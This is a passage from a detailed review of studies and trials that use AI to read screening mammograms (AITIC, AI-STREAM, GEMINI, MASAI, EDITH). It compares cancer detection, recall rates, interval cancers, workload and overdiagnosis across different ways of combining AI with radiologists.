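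Most of the extra cancers were of less threatening kinds. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an account by Transpara's manufacturer, reports 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ. A higher proportion of the invasive cancers were small, low-grade tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This could mean earlier detection of dangerous cancers, overdiagnosis of harmless ones, or both, and a paired trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

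### Cancers in the mammograms nobody would have read

In the AI strategy, radiologists skipped the roughly 19,900 Córdoba mammograms with low AI scores. Radiologists still read these mammograms in the standard strategy and could recall the women, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone. The researchers could also use these readings to find cancers that the AI would have missed.

ScreenPoint Medical reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and that reading without AI missed 54. The difference is 43, but the published detection rates imply a difference of only about 30, so the two numbers can't both be counts of cancers that one strategy found and the other missed. Some of the 11 may also have been in high-scoring mammograms that radiologists read and judged normal, rather than in unread ones. If the count of 11 is complete, the unread group contained at most 11 cancers that standard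 reading found, or about 0.6 per 1,000, which is less than a tenth of the rate among all the women.

In the standard strategy, ten of the 11 tumours had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists. ScreenPoint Medical takes this as a sign that the tumours were hard to see. It also means a single radiologist reading those mammograms would have missed about half of the tumours.

These figures do not include cancers that both strategies missed. Such cancers matter for judging whether a low score is reassuring, even though double reading would not have caught them either. In the earlier retrospective Córdoba study, 11 of the 13 cancers among the low-scoring mammograms were interval cancers. AITIC's main outcomes of workload, detection and recall would not reveal such cases.

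Fast-growing cancers can also receive low scores. The German researchers published the scores of the 13 cancers that Transpara had failed to flag. Four scored below 8, so the Córdoba rule would have left those mammograms unread. One was a carcinoma in situ, and the other three were triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target. Double reading had found all four. Lehnen and colleagues caution that the numbers are small and that MASAI's results do not support the worry. Still, both studies used Transpara 1.7, and a programme that leaves mammograms unread would need to know what kinds of cancer it is missing as well as how many.

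### AI alone in the Korean AI-STREAM study

South Korea normally has one radiologist read each mammogram. Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, studied 24,543 women screened at six academic hospitals in 2021 and 2022. A breast radiologist with more than ten years' experience read each mammogram and recorded a decision, then recorded another after seeing the AI's marks and scores. That radiologist also made the final decision on recall. The researchers separately calculated what would have happened if every woman with an AI score of 10 or more out of 100 had been recalled.

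| Reader | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 | Recall rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breast radiologist | 123 | 5.01 | 4.48% |
| Breast radiologist with AI | 140 | 5.70 | 4.53% |
| AI alone | 128 | 5.21 | 6.25% |
| General radiologist | 95 | 3.87 | 6.31% |
| General radiologist with AI | 120 | 4.89 | 6.89% |

AI alone flagged 435 more women than the unaided breast radiologists and detected five more cancers. The difference in cancers could easily be due to chance, and the uncertainty is wide enough that AI might detect about one fewer cancer per 1,000 women than the radiologists, a fifth of what they found. Chang and colleagues planned this comparison as exploratory, so it does not test non-inferiority.

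AI alone flagged about 6% of women in both the Stockholm and Korean studies. In Stockholm, the consensus meeting reduced the recall rate to 1.5%. The Korean rate was calculated without human review of the AI's flags, and it stayed above the radiologists' own recall rate. A threshold of 10 is also low for a system that orders recalls by itself. It suits decision support, and Chang and colleagues say that an independent reader may need a higher threshold.

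The study was prospective, but no woman was recalled on the AI's result alone. If the AI flagged a woman's mammogram and the radiologist still considered it normal, she had no further tests. The radiologists who used AI therefore found 100% of the known screen-detected cancers by definition, and AI alone could at best equal them. This design made it almost inevitable that AI would perform best when assisting breast radiologists, as *The AI-STREAM Study*, a post about the research, reports.

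General radiologists, who do most of South Korea's screening, missed many more cancers. AI alone found 33 more cancers than they did, at almost the same recall rate. The radiologists read the images afterwards as a simulation, and may do better when their decisions affect patients. The result still suggests that standalone AI could improve screening where the only reader is not a specialist, but worsen it where two specialists read and then confer. Final results, including interval cancers from the national cancer registry, are due after 2026.

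### From clearing low-risk mammograms to reading alone

An AI that can safely clear two-thirds of mammograms as normal may still be unable to read the rest alone, because the two tasks use different parts of its scoring scale. To clear mammograms, it only has to avoid giving cancers very low scores, but to read alone it must also pick out the few women who need tests from among those whose mammograms look somewhat suspicious. In Córdoba, the AI sent about 11,400 women's mammograms to the radiologists, who recalled about 1,700 of the women. If the AI had recalled everyone it did not clear, the recall rate would have been 36%.

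A higher threshold would reduce recalls but miss more cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* shows how quickly missed cancers increase with the threshold in old Norwegian records. The first three rows use a score designed for clearing normal mammograms, and the last uses the same system's score for picking out suspicious ones.

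| Lowest-scoring mammograms passed as normal | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.4% | 18.9% |
| 70% | 1.8% | 34.5% |
| 90% | 7.1% | 61.6% |
| 97% | 18.5% | 81.0% |

If the AI had passed 70% of mammograms as normal, it would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that the radiologists found. If it had read alone and recalled 3% of women, roughly as many as Norwegian radiologists recall, it would have missed 1,106 of them. It would also have flagged 344 interval cancers that the radiologists had missed, although some of those may not have been visible at the time. Overall, it would have flagged 67% of the screen-detected and interval cancers, compared with the 77% that double reading found. An AI system can therefore be good at clearing mammograms but still perform worse alone than two radiologists.

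A consensus meeting avoids much of this problem. A programme can set a low threshold so that the AI catches more cancers, and people at the meeting can then remove the false alarms. This is how AI alone performed nearly as well as two radiologists in Stockholm. The meeting needs experienced breast radiologists, though, and a programme in which radiologists no longer did the initial reading would have to find another way to train them. Dembrower and colleagues list radiologist training, medical responsibility and public acceptance among the questions that AI-only reading raises.

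They also say that a programme would first have to make sure someone or something considers earlier mammograms, current symptoms and previous cancers. A woman who mentions a new lump at screening, for example, may need tests whatever her score. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues say that if no radiologist sees most of the images, a programme needs automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI. Otherwise a blurred or badly positioned mammogram could get a low score, and nobody would notice that it needed repeating. ScreenPoint Medical states that Transpara's European certificate and American clearance cover its use as a reading aid, but not reading without a radiologist.

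## AI as an additional check on mammograms that humans call normal

A programme can avoid the risks of AI-only reading by keeping both human readers and using AI only to check the mammograms they called normal. Supporters argue that AI can then find more cancers but can't cause the programme to miss one that two humans would have found. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe this role as a "safety net".

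### Who favours keeping both readers

The European Commission's guidelines suggest adding AI support to double reading and advise against a single reader supported by AI. Both recommendations are conditional, and the Commission rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. The guidelines do not specifically endorse using AI to check mammograms after humans have called them normal, because "support" can also mean showing readers the software's marks while they read.

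The ten Italian societies that want AI to decide which mammograms need two radiologists also suggest adding it to double reading, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. AuntMinnieEurope reports that they advise against using AI as the second reader because they consider the technology too immature for such widespread use. These positions are hard to reconcile, because when a low score means that only one radiologist reads a mammogram, AI has in effect replaced the second reader. The shortage of radiologists helps explain the compromise. Silvia Deandrea, president of the Italian Mammography Screening Group, says many regions lack the staff to extend screening to women aged 45–49 and 70–74.

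Women also tend to prefer two human readers. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 Australians to choose between imaginary screening programmes. Participants most preferred two specialists who could both see the AI's results, then one specialist and one AI, then triage, then AI alone. They would have accepted AI in place of one reader if results came 10 days sooner. For triage they wanted results 21 days sooner, which is impossible in a service that returns results in about two weeks. Many probably formed their opinions during the survey, since only 21% had known that two radiologists read each mammogram.

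In *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a survey of 47 Swedish breast radiologists, 14 preferred adding AI to double reading and 21 preferred replacing one of the two readers with AI.

### How the additional review works

In the Scottish and Hungarian studies, two people first read every mammogram without seeing the AI's assessment, and a third settled disagreements. The AI assessed the same images separately. If the humans decided to recall a woman, she was recalled regardless of the AI's assessment. If neither the humans nor the AI flagged her mammogram, she got a normal result. If only the AI flagged it, experienced readers looked at it again with the suspicious areas outlined, and could recall her or confirm the normal result.

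The German study by Lehnen and colleagues separated the two steps less strictly. The AI's flags went to the ordinary consensus meeting, where, as in Stockholm, a low score could have led the panel to dismiss a radiologist's justified suspicion. We can be sure that AI cannot cause a miss only if the humans make their final decision before they see its result.

The claim also depends on readers staying just as careful when they know software will check their work. In Scotland, double reading found more cancers during the study than in an earlier study at the same centre (9.7 against 8.0 per 1,000), which gives no sign that readers became less careful. But the researchers suggest that pandemic delays to screening may have raised the number of cancers, and that readers may have done better because they knew about the study. The result also doesn't rule out that readers would become less careful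 after years of routine use.

### GEMINI in Scotland

GEMINI took place in the NHS Grampian screening service in Aberdeen from February to October 2023. It used Mia, the product that Sharma and colleagues had tested on old British and Hungarian records. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports results for 10,889 women, among whom ordinary double reading found 106 cancers.

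The AI flagged 1,345 mammograms that human readers had called normal, about one in eight of all examinations. Two or three senior readers, from a pool of five, reviewed each one. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. The extra reviews raised cancer detection by 1.0 per 1,000 women, or 10.4%, and recalls by 11.3%. One in five of the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, similar to the centre's usual rate of 21.9%.

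A researcher who timed the reviews with a stopwatch found that 63% took 30 seconds or less and about 90% took a minute or less. Reviewers recalled fewer than 1% of the women whose cases they settled within 30 seconds, compared with 17% of those whose cases took one to two minutes. Besides finding no change since an earlier mammogram, reviewers most often dismissed a flag because the marked area looked benign (30%) or showed calcium in a blood vessel (7%).

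Using AI this way adds to overall reading time, because the reviews come on top of the ordinary readings. The researchers conclude that it does not, because about 90% of the reviews were at least as quick as an ordinary reading. If every timed review had taken the upper limit of its time band, the panel would have spent about 18 hours on them. With two or three people reviewing each case, that is 36 to 54 hours of staff time, or roughly three to five hours per additional cancer.

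Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive. Six of these were grade 2 and one was grade 3, the high grade, in which cells look most abnormal. The other four cancers were confined to the ducts, and three of them were high-grade. Seven of the 11 measured under 15 mm, two were larger, and two were of unknown size. Only one of the 11 was both invasive and high-grade, although the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) describes most of the additional cancers as "invasive and high grade".

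Human readers had already raised suspicions about four of the 11, but arbitrators dismissed them before the AI-assisted review. The AI gave people a second chance to act on those suspicions.

### Simulated replacement of the second reader

The researchers decided in advance on 17 ways of using the AI. Besides the live review, they simulated the same review with a stricter threshold, five workflows in which AI replaced the second reader for some mammograms, and ten combinations. The table compares five of the 17 with ordinary double reading. The workload figures are based on only one person doing each additional review.

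| Use of AI | Cancers found | Recall rate | Human readings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Additional review, as used live | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Additional review, stricter threshold | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| Replaces second reader when AI and first reader both say normal | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Replaces second reader whenever AI and first reader agree | −0.9% | −5.8% | −44% |
| Replacement for agreed normals, plus live additional review | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

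The last row shows the researchers' main workflow, which would have avoided about 59 recalls after both the first reader and the AI had rated the mammogram normal. None of those women had a cancer that screening found. The additional review would have found 11 cancers and added 55 recalls, so the total number of recalls would hardly have changed. With two people on the review panel, the workload saving falls from 31% to 25%, and with three it falls to 19%.

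When the AI and the first reader disagreed, these simulations used the human second reader's recorded decision, so the results don't depend on assumptions about how arbitrators would have resolved the disagreement. This makes them more reliable than the results of many simulations of full replacement. However, GEMINI did not test full replacement, because the AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first.

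The finding that no cancers were lost also rests on just 106 cancers, so the true loss could plausibly be almost 3%. Data on interval cancers take three years to collect and are not yet available. The simulation assumes that first readers would be equally careful if they knew that often no other person would read the mammogram.

### The Hungarian and German studies

Ng and colleagues introduced an earlier version of Mia at four Hungarian screening sites in three stages. At first, one senior radiologist at one site reviewed the mammograms the AI flagged. In a larger pilot, three senior radiologists each read every flagged mammogram, and one then made the final decision. In routine use from July 2022, one of the three decided alone. Several of the study's authors worked for Kheiron, Mia's manufacturer.

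The German study used Transpara and covered six sites in 2023 and 2024. Two readers and a programme director reviewed each flagged case.

| Study | Women | Reviews added by AI | Extra recalls | Extra cancers | Extra cancers per 1,000 | Reviews per extra cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hungary, first pilot | 3,746 | 396 | 6 | 6 | 1.6 | 66 |
| Hungary, larger pilot | 9,112 | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 1.4 | 79 |
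| Hungary, routine use | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 0.7 | 108 |
| Scotland (GEMINI) | 10,889 | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 1.0 | 122 |
| Germany | 15,356 | 861 | 149 | 10 | 0.7 | 86 |

The larger Hungarian pilot includes the women from the first, so the Hungarian total is 24 additional cancers and 70 additional recalls. The table counts each reviewed mammogram once, however many people read it. In the larger pilot, the 79 reviews per cancer involved about 236 individual readings.

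The gain in Hungary halved between the larger pilot and routine use. The sites had adopted a stricter threshold to limit their workload, but this probably doesn't explain the whole drop. When Ng and colleagues applied an even stricter threshold to the pilot data, the AI still flagged 11 of the 13 additional cancers. The pilot's gain may have been larger because three people reviewed each case, or the difference may be due to chance.

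That even stricter threshold would have required far fewer reviews for each additional cancer found. In routine use, it would have cut reviews from 1,186 to 457 while still finding ten of the 11 additional cancers, or about 46 reviews per cancer. In Scotland, it would have led to 896 reviews and found ten cancers, or about 90 reviews per cancer.

The German meeting recalled 17% of the women only the AI had flagged, compared with 4% in Scotland and in routine use in Hungary. It made about 15 additional recalls for each additional cancer, three times as many as in Scotland, without finding more cancers per 1,000 women. Differences in the software and the women screened may have contributed, but recalling more of the women the AI flags doesn't necessarily find more cancers. Adding AI to two radiologists also found more cancers in the Stockholm study.

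### More work for senior readers

The most practical objection to this role is that it adds work for readers, who are already scarce. At Scotland's live threshold, for every 2 million women whose mammograms the AI could process, a programme would need about 250,000 additional reviews and would find about 2,000 more cancers. It would also have to pay for the software on top of two readers. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, a response to a new British trial of AI in breast screening, the Royal College of Radiologists warns that the technology will not solve the immediate need for more radiologists.

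A stricter threshold would help, and so might software that compares a mammogram with earlier ones, since that comparison was the reason for over half of the Scottish dismissals. But even then, using AI only as an additional check would not save work. Ng and colleagues propose offsetting the additional reviews by also using AI as an independent second reader. Gerald Lip, clinical director for breast screening in north-east Scotland and one of the GEMINI researchers, favours replacing one human reader for normal examinations. Both proposals could save a lot of reading time, but they give up the main advantage of the cautious position, which is that two people read every mammogram.

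### Possible overdiagnosis

Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women. In Germany, nine of the ten were invasive. All nine responded to hormones, lacked the HER2 growth receptor, and had few dividing cells, which are the features of a slow-growing type called Luminal A. None had spread to the lymph nodes, and five were no larger than 1 cm. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern raises concerns about overdiagnosis.

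The other studies give somewhat more reason to expect a benefit. Of the 18 additional Hungarian cancers whose type was known, 15 were invasive, and three of the four Scottish cancers confined to the ducts were high-grade. Lip says doctors would not have caught the Scottish cancers as early without AI, which is very likely true but doesn't show that earlier detection helped every woman.

The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites lower false-positive rates with AI in Denmark's screening programme. This does not answer the objection, because a false alarm that further tests rule out is a different harm from treatment for a harmless cancer. In the same Danish figures, the share of tumours of 1 cm or less rose from 36.6% to 44.9%.

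A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence, but the Hungarian researchers had only two to nine months of follow-up, and the Scottish team still has to collect its data. Even with those data, every woman in these studies was eligible for the additional check, so researchers would have to compare their interval cancer rates with those from earlier years or other regions, where other things may differ.

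### What carries over to an independent reader

Results from using AI as an additional check are better evidence of the gains from replacing the second reader than of the safety of doing so. If the software had replaced the second reader, it would still have flagged all 11 additional Scottish cancers. If the first reader had passed the mammogram, this disagreement would have sent it to arbitration. However, the Scottish panel was told to recall women even for subtle changes. Ordinary arbitrators, who had already dismissed four of these cancers, might recall fewer women.

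Removing a human reader means missing some cancers that only that person would have seen, which cannot happen when AI is an additional check. Ng and colleagues did not report how often the AI missed cancers that the humans had found, so this loss cannot be estimated from their study. Lehnen and colleagues did, and estimated that one radiologist paired with AI would have found the ten additional cancers but missed four or five others.

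A programme that replaced a radiologist with AI could find more cancers overall without finding more of the more aggressive ones. In Germany, the AI flagged 53 of 59 Luminal A-like cancers, while the average radiologist flagged about 40. Of the 40 other invasive cancers, which are generally more aggressive, the AI flagged 35 and the average radiologist about 36, but 40 cancers are too few to settle the question.

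Technical failures would also have more serious consequences if AI were an independent reader rather than an additional check. In Scotland, an IT fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and the software could not process those of another 1,260. All these women still had two human readings. If the AI had been the second reader, staff would have had to read more than 6,000 additional mammograms. The AI also flagged more mammograms than in an earlier study at the same centre (14.6% against 13.0%), possibly because of an update to the mammography machines' software. The AI's manufacturer had recommended recalibration, but the team lacked the time and approvals to do it. Because the AI was an additional check, the higher rate led to more reviews. If it had flagged fewer mammograms instead, women would still have had ordinary double reading, but using it as an independent reader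 could have led to missed cancers.

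## Randomised trials and the comparison they have not yet made

Paired studies such as ScreenTrustCAD and AITIC cannot show which method of reading leads to fewer interval cancers, but a randomised trial can. The Swedish trial MASAI randomised more than 100,000 women, and those screened with AI support did at least as well as those screened without it. However, MASAI did not use AI as an independent reader. The British trial EDITH will, but it began recruiting only in November 2026.

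### How MASAI divided the reading

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomised 105,934 women at four screening sites in south-west Sweden. They excluded almost nobody, so women with breast implants, a moderate family risk or an earlier breast cancer took part. Only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, is the first of three main reports and describes the procedure and the results for the first 80,033 women.

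Each woman had her mammogram as usual. The hospital's image archive then assigned it to one of two groups, so neither she nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and the second could see the first one's opinion. In the other group, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it.

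| Score | Radiologists | Shown to them | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–7 | One | Score | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | Score and marks | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | Score and marks | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The software failed to score another 306 mammograms, which went through ordinary double reading. Radiologists looked at each image without the software's marks before turning them on, but they knew the score from the start. The software put a special flag on the riskiest 1% or so, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could also take any difficult case to a consensus meeting. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, which ruled out one of the 16. The radiologists could not avoid knowing which group they were reading, so each rolled a die before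 a session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score in advance to influence their decisions. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women if they knew that cancer is rare among low-scoring mammograms, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew that it is common among high-scoring ones. MASAI therefore used an influence that independent reading is meant to prevent.

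### More cancers from fewer readings

The first report was a safety check. The researchers could have stopped the trial if detection under single reading had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, from the programme's usual rate of about 5. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported detection, recalls and workload for everyone in the trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added two years of follow-up.

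| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

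The detection rate was 29% higher with AI support (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, so the number of false alarms hardly changed. In Córdoba, the AI strategy had led to about seven more recalls for each additional cancer detected.

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings. The researchers counted readings rather than hours, and a radiologist may take longer over a mammogram that nobody else will read. Lång and colleagues estimate that, at 50 readings an hour, the saving among the first 80,000 women equalled 4.6 months of one radiologist's time. The share of cases that went to a consensus meeting did not change. In the simulations by Sharma and colleagues, however, arbitrations almost quadrupled when AI replaced a reader. The difference makes sense, because a disagreement between AI and a radiologist in MASAI could not trigger a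 further decision.

All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine, one version of one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists. They recalled about 2% of women in the control group, roughly half the British rate. A programme with less experienced readers or a higher recall rate could get a different result.

### Whether interval cancers fell

MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The upper limit was just within the 20% margin, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

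The trial did not show a reduction, because chance alone would often produce a gap as large as 82 against 93 (P = 0.41). But the *Lancet*'s press release, reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presents the 12% as an established effect of AI, as does Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

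MASAI also met its non-inferiority margin only narrowly. AI-supported reading passed because its interval cancer rate happened to be somewhat lower than the control group's. If the two rates had been identical and the confidence interval proportionally as wide, the upper limit would have been an increase of about 34% in interval cancers, and the trial would have missed its margin. MASAI is therefore good evidence against a large increase in interval cancers but weaker evidence against a small one.

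The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = 0.031), but it is not separate proof that AI prevented interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. With 338 cancers found at screening and interval cancers unchanged at 93, sensitivity would have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening, and would appear even if all of them were harmless.

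### Why MASAI did not test an independent reader

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, and radiologists made every recall decision. Jessie Gommers, first author of the final report, says in ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

MASAI does support having fewer radiologists read each mammogram. For 92% of the women in the AI group, one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two. This is close to replacing the second reader, and no other completed trial offers such strong evidence that a programme can do without a second human for most women. But the AI in MASAI differed from an independent reader in two ways. An independent reader's flag sends a case to arbitration even if the human reader saw nothing suspicious. In MASAI, a score of 10 brought in a second radiologist, but if both radiologists thought the mammogram was normal,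 the woman got a normal result. Also, when AI is an independent reader, the radiologist can decide without knowing the AI's result, whereas MASAI's radiologists always knew the score.

The results for high-scoring mammograms depended heavily on the radiologists. In the first report, they recalled 416 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10, and half of those recalled had cancer. Even among the 490 women with the special flag, they recalled only 189. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have raised the recall rate from 2.2% to above 7%.

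Among mammograms with low scores (1 to 7), radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 they read. This supports leaving such mammograms unread by radiologists, as the AI strategy in AITIC did. But of the 440 recalls among women whose mammograms had a single reading, 114 were based on symptoms the women had reported, which AI that assesses only images would not take into account.

### Earlier detection or overdiagnosis

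Because the groups were formed at random, they should have started with about the same number of cancers. After two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of 65. Either AI-supported reading found many cancers earlier, and the control group will catch up at later screenings, or some of the cancers it found would never have caused harm.

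Subtracting the published counts for the two groups shows which kinds of cancer make up the difference. Luminal A cancers are the slow-growing invasive type that made up most of the additional cancers in the German study. The luminal A row includes every invasive cancer not counted as another subtype, so it may include a few of unknown type.

| Kind of cancer | Difference at screening | Difference in interval cancers | Difference in total |
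|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invasive, other than luminal A | +21 | −16 | +5 |
| Invasive, luminal A | +32 | +2 | +34 |
| In situ | +23 | +3 | +26 |
| All | +76 | −11 | +65 |

The first row shows the pattern expected from earlier detection. Radiologists with AI found 21 more of the generally more aggressive cancers at screening, and 16 fewer appeared between screenings. Women whose cancers were found at screening instead of between screenings probably benefited. Luminal A and in situ cancers show no such shift, and they account for 60 of the 65 additional diagnoses.

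That pattern fits overdiagnosis, but it also fits harmful tumours that grow slowly. A slow-growing tumour missed at one screening will usually still cause no symptoms two years later, so finding it early would not reduce interval cancers within that time, even though the tumour could eventually spread. The trial was not designed to test this comparison, and all these differences involve such small numbers that a few cases either way would change the table.

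Other details make it unlikely that most of the additional cancers detected were harmless. About half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. Screening found 58 more invasive cancers of 2 cm or smaller but only 53 more invasive cancers in total, so it found slightly fewer large ones. There were also fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48). Older computer-aided detection had a worse record. Lång and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and colleagues in which in situ diagnoses rose by 34% after the technology was introduced, while invasive diagnoses did not rise. In MASAI, detection of invasive cancers rose by 24%.

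Later screening rounds could help show whether the extra cancers found with AI reflect earlier detection or overdiagnosis. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, fewer should remain to be found in the AI group at the next round, and the two groups' cumulative totals should converge. If the totals stay apart for years, overdiagnosis is the more likely explanation. This test works only while the control group is screened without AI. Once both groups have AI support, it will find harmless tumours in the control group too, and the totals will converge even if the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. Control groups may already be getting AI support, since Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use it.

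### EDITH and its three arms

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is the trial that comes closest to the missing comparison. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. All 21 centres named there are in England, though the trial's information for women also mentions Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

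The trial's start slipped repeatedly. pharmaphorum's *NHS trial puts AI for breast cancer screening under scrutiny* reported that invitations would begin in April 2025. The ethics committee approved the trial in November 2025, and the registry gave 1 May 2026 as the first enrolment date. Recruitment began at Cambridge University Hospitals in November 2026, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman that draws on BBC interviews. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) also reported on 4 December that recruitment was under way.

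| Arm | Reading | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Two people | Nothing |
| AI as second reader | One person, then AI | Its disagreement with the person sends the case to arbitration |
| AI triage | AI, then one person for low-risk mammograms and two for high-risk ones | Readers know its result, and a very high score always leads to arbitration |

In the second row, AI is the independent reader. The registry's stated objective is for AI to replace the second reader. The information for the public makes this easy to miss, because it describes an AI that looks for cancers the expert "might have missed", which sounds like an additional check after double reading.

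People keep control of recalls in every arm. At least one person reads each mammogram, and either a third expert or a panel settles disagreements. The registry also states that at least two people make the final decisions. This cannot apply to every normal result, because nobody else has to look when one person and the AI both see nothing suspicious. It probably means that one person and the AI cannot recall a woman on their own. The May version of the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) also stated that two people would be involved, but the university's later *Information for the public* states only that at least one will read the images. The later document also describes the AI as "accurate", while the earlier one described it as being as accurate as a human expert. The more modest wording is better, because the trial includes products from four companies and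 past studies found large differences between products.

The researchers randomly allocate whole clinic days to the three arms in equal proportions, so everyone screened at a centre on the same day has her mammogram read in the same way. This suits a service that reads mammograms in batches. Every centre takes part in all three arms, so differences between centres are not mistaken for an effect of AI. Each centre uses one randomly chosen AI product. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers will run the products on its stored mammograms to see which works best with each mammography machine.

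The AI will be unable to read some mammograms, for instance because of implants. Two people will read these, but the women will still count in the arm they were allocated to. Counting them this way makes any effect of AI look slightly smaller, but it also gives a realistic estimate of what the whole service would gain, which is not possible in studies that exclude such women.

### What would count as success in EDITH

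The EDITH researchers will compare each AI arm separately with standard reading on two main outcomes, cancer detection and recall. For detection, they want to show that an AI arm is better, and they regard at least one more cancer per 1,000 women as clinically meaningful, a figure they took from MASAI. For recall, an AI arm is non-inferior if it leads to no more than two additional recalls per 1,000.

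The recall margin is far stricter than the five percentage points of specificity that Kelly and colleagues and Warren and colleagues allowed. With 220,000 women per arm and a recall rate of about 4%, EDITH's result would be uncertain by roughly 1.2 recalls per 1,000 in either direction, before allowing for clinic days. To pass, the observed increase in recalls would therefore have to stay below about 0.8 per 1,000. In MASAI, recalls rose by 1.5 per 1,000 and detection by 1.4. The same increase in recalls would fail the test in EDITH, even though almost all of it came from additional cancers.

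The detection target may be just as hard for the independent reader to reach. In the London experiment by Warren and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI raised detection after arbitration from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000, far short of the target of one more cancer per 1,000. If EDITH gives a similar result, that arm will not be superior. AI could still be useful to a service short of readers, because the confidence interval should be narrow enough to rule out a loss of much more than half a cancer per 1,000. The registered hypothesis for detection is oddly worded. Read literally, it requires the researchers to prove that the difference is at least one per 1,000, which they would rarely manage if the true difference were exactly one. The planned sample size fits the more usual aim of showing any difference at all.

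The registry lists the main analysis for the end of the four-year trial, before interval cancers are known. It gives 30 November 2028 as the last enrolment date, but recruitment started almost seven months late, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will run over the next three years. Because screenings are three years apart, complete interval cancer results are unlikely before about 2032. The researchers will also record cancers found at the next screening round, the size and grade of tumours, reading workload, AI failures and costs.

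In University of Warwick's *Warwick professor to lead cutting edge trial*, Wes Streeting, then Health Secretary, said that the technology "enables just one" specialist to do the screening work of two "safely and efficiently", a claim that EDITH was set up to test. Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the trial's two leaders, told the BBC that the researchers must make sure AI does not cause needless recalls and that they want to avoid overdiagnosis, as The New Statesman reports. The NHS will change its procedures only if reading with AI proves as safe and effective as current practice, according to a Cambridge University statement covered by Zhang (2026) in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

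### Other registered trials

Several other trials randomise some use of AI in mammography, but their comparisons can differ considerably. The American trial PRISM tests decision support. It allocates hundreds of thousands of mammograms to a radiologist working alone or with Transpara, and a radiologist makes the final decision in both groups, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*. The result will matter in the United States, where one person reads each mammogram, but it cannot show whether AI could replace one of two readers.

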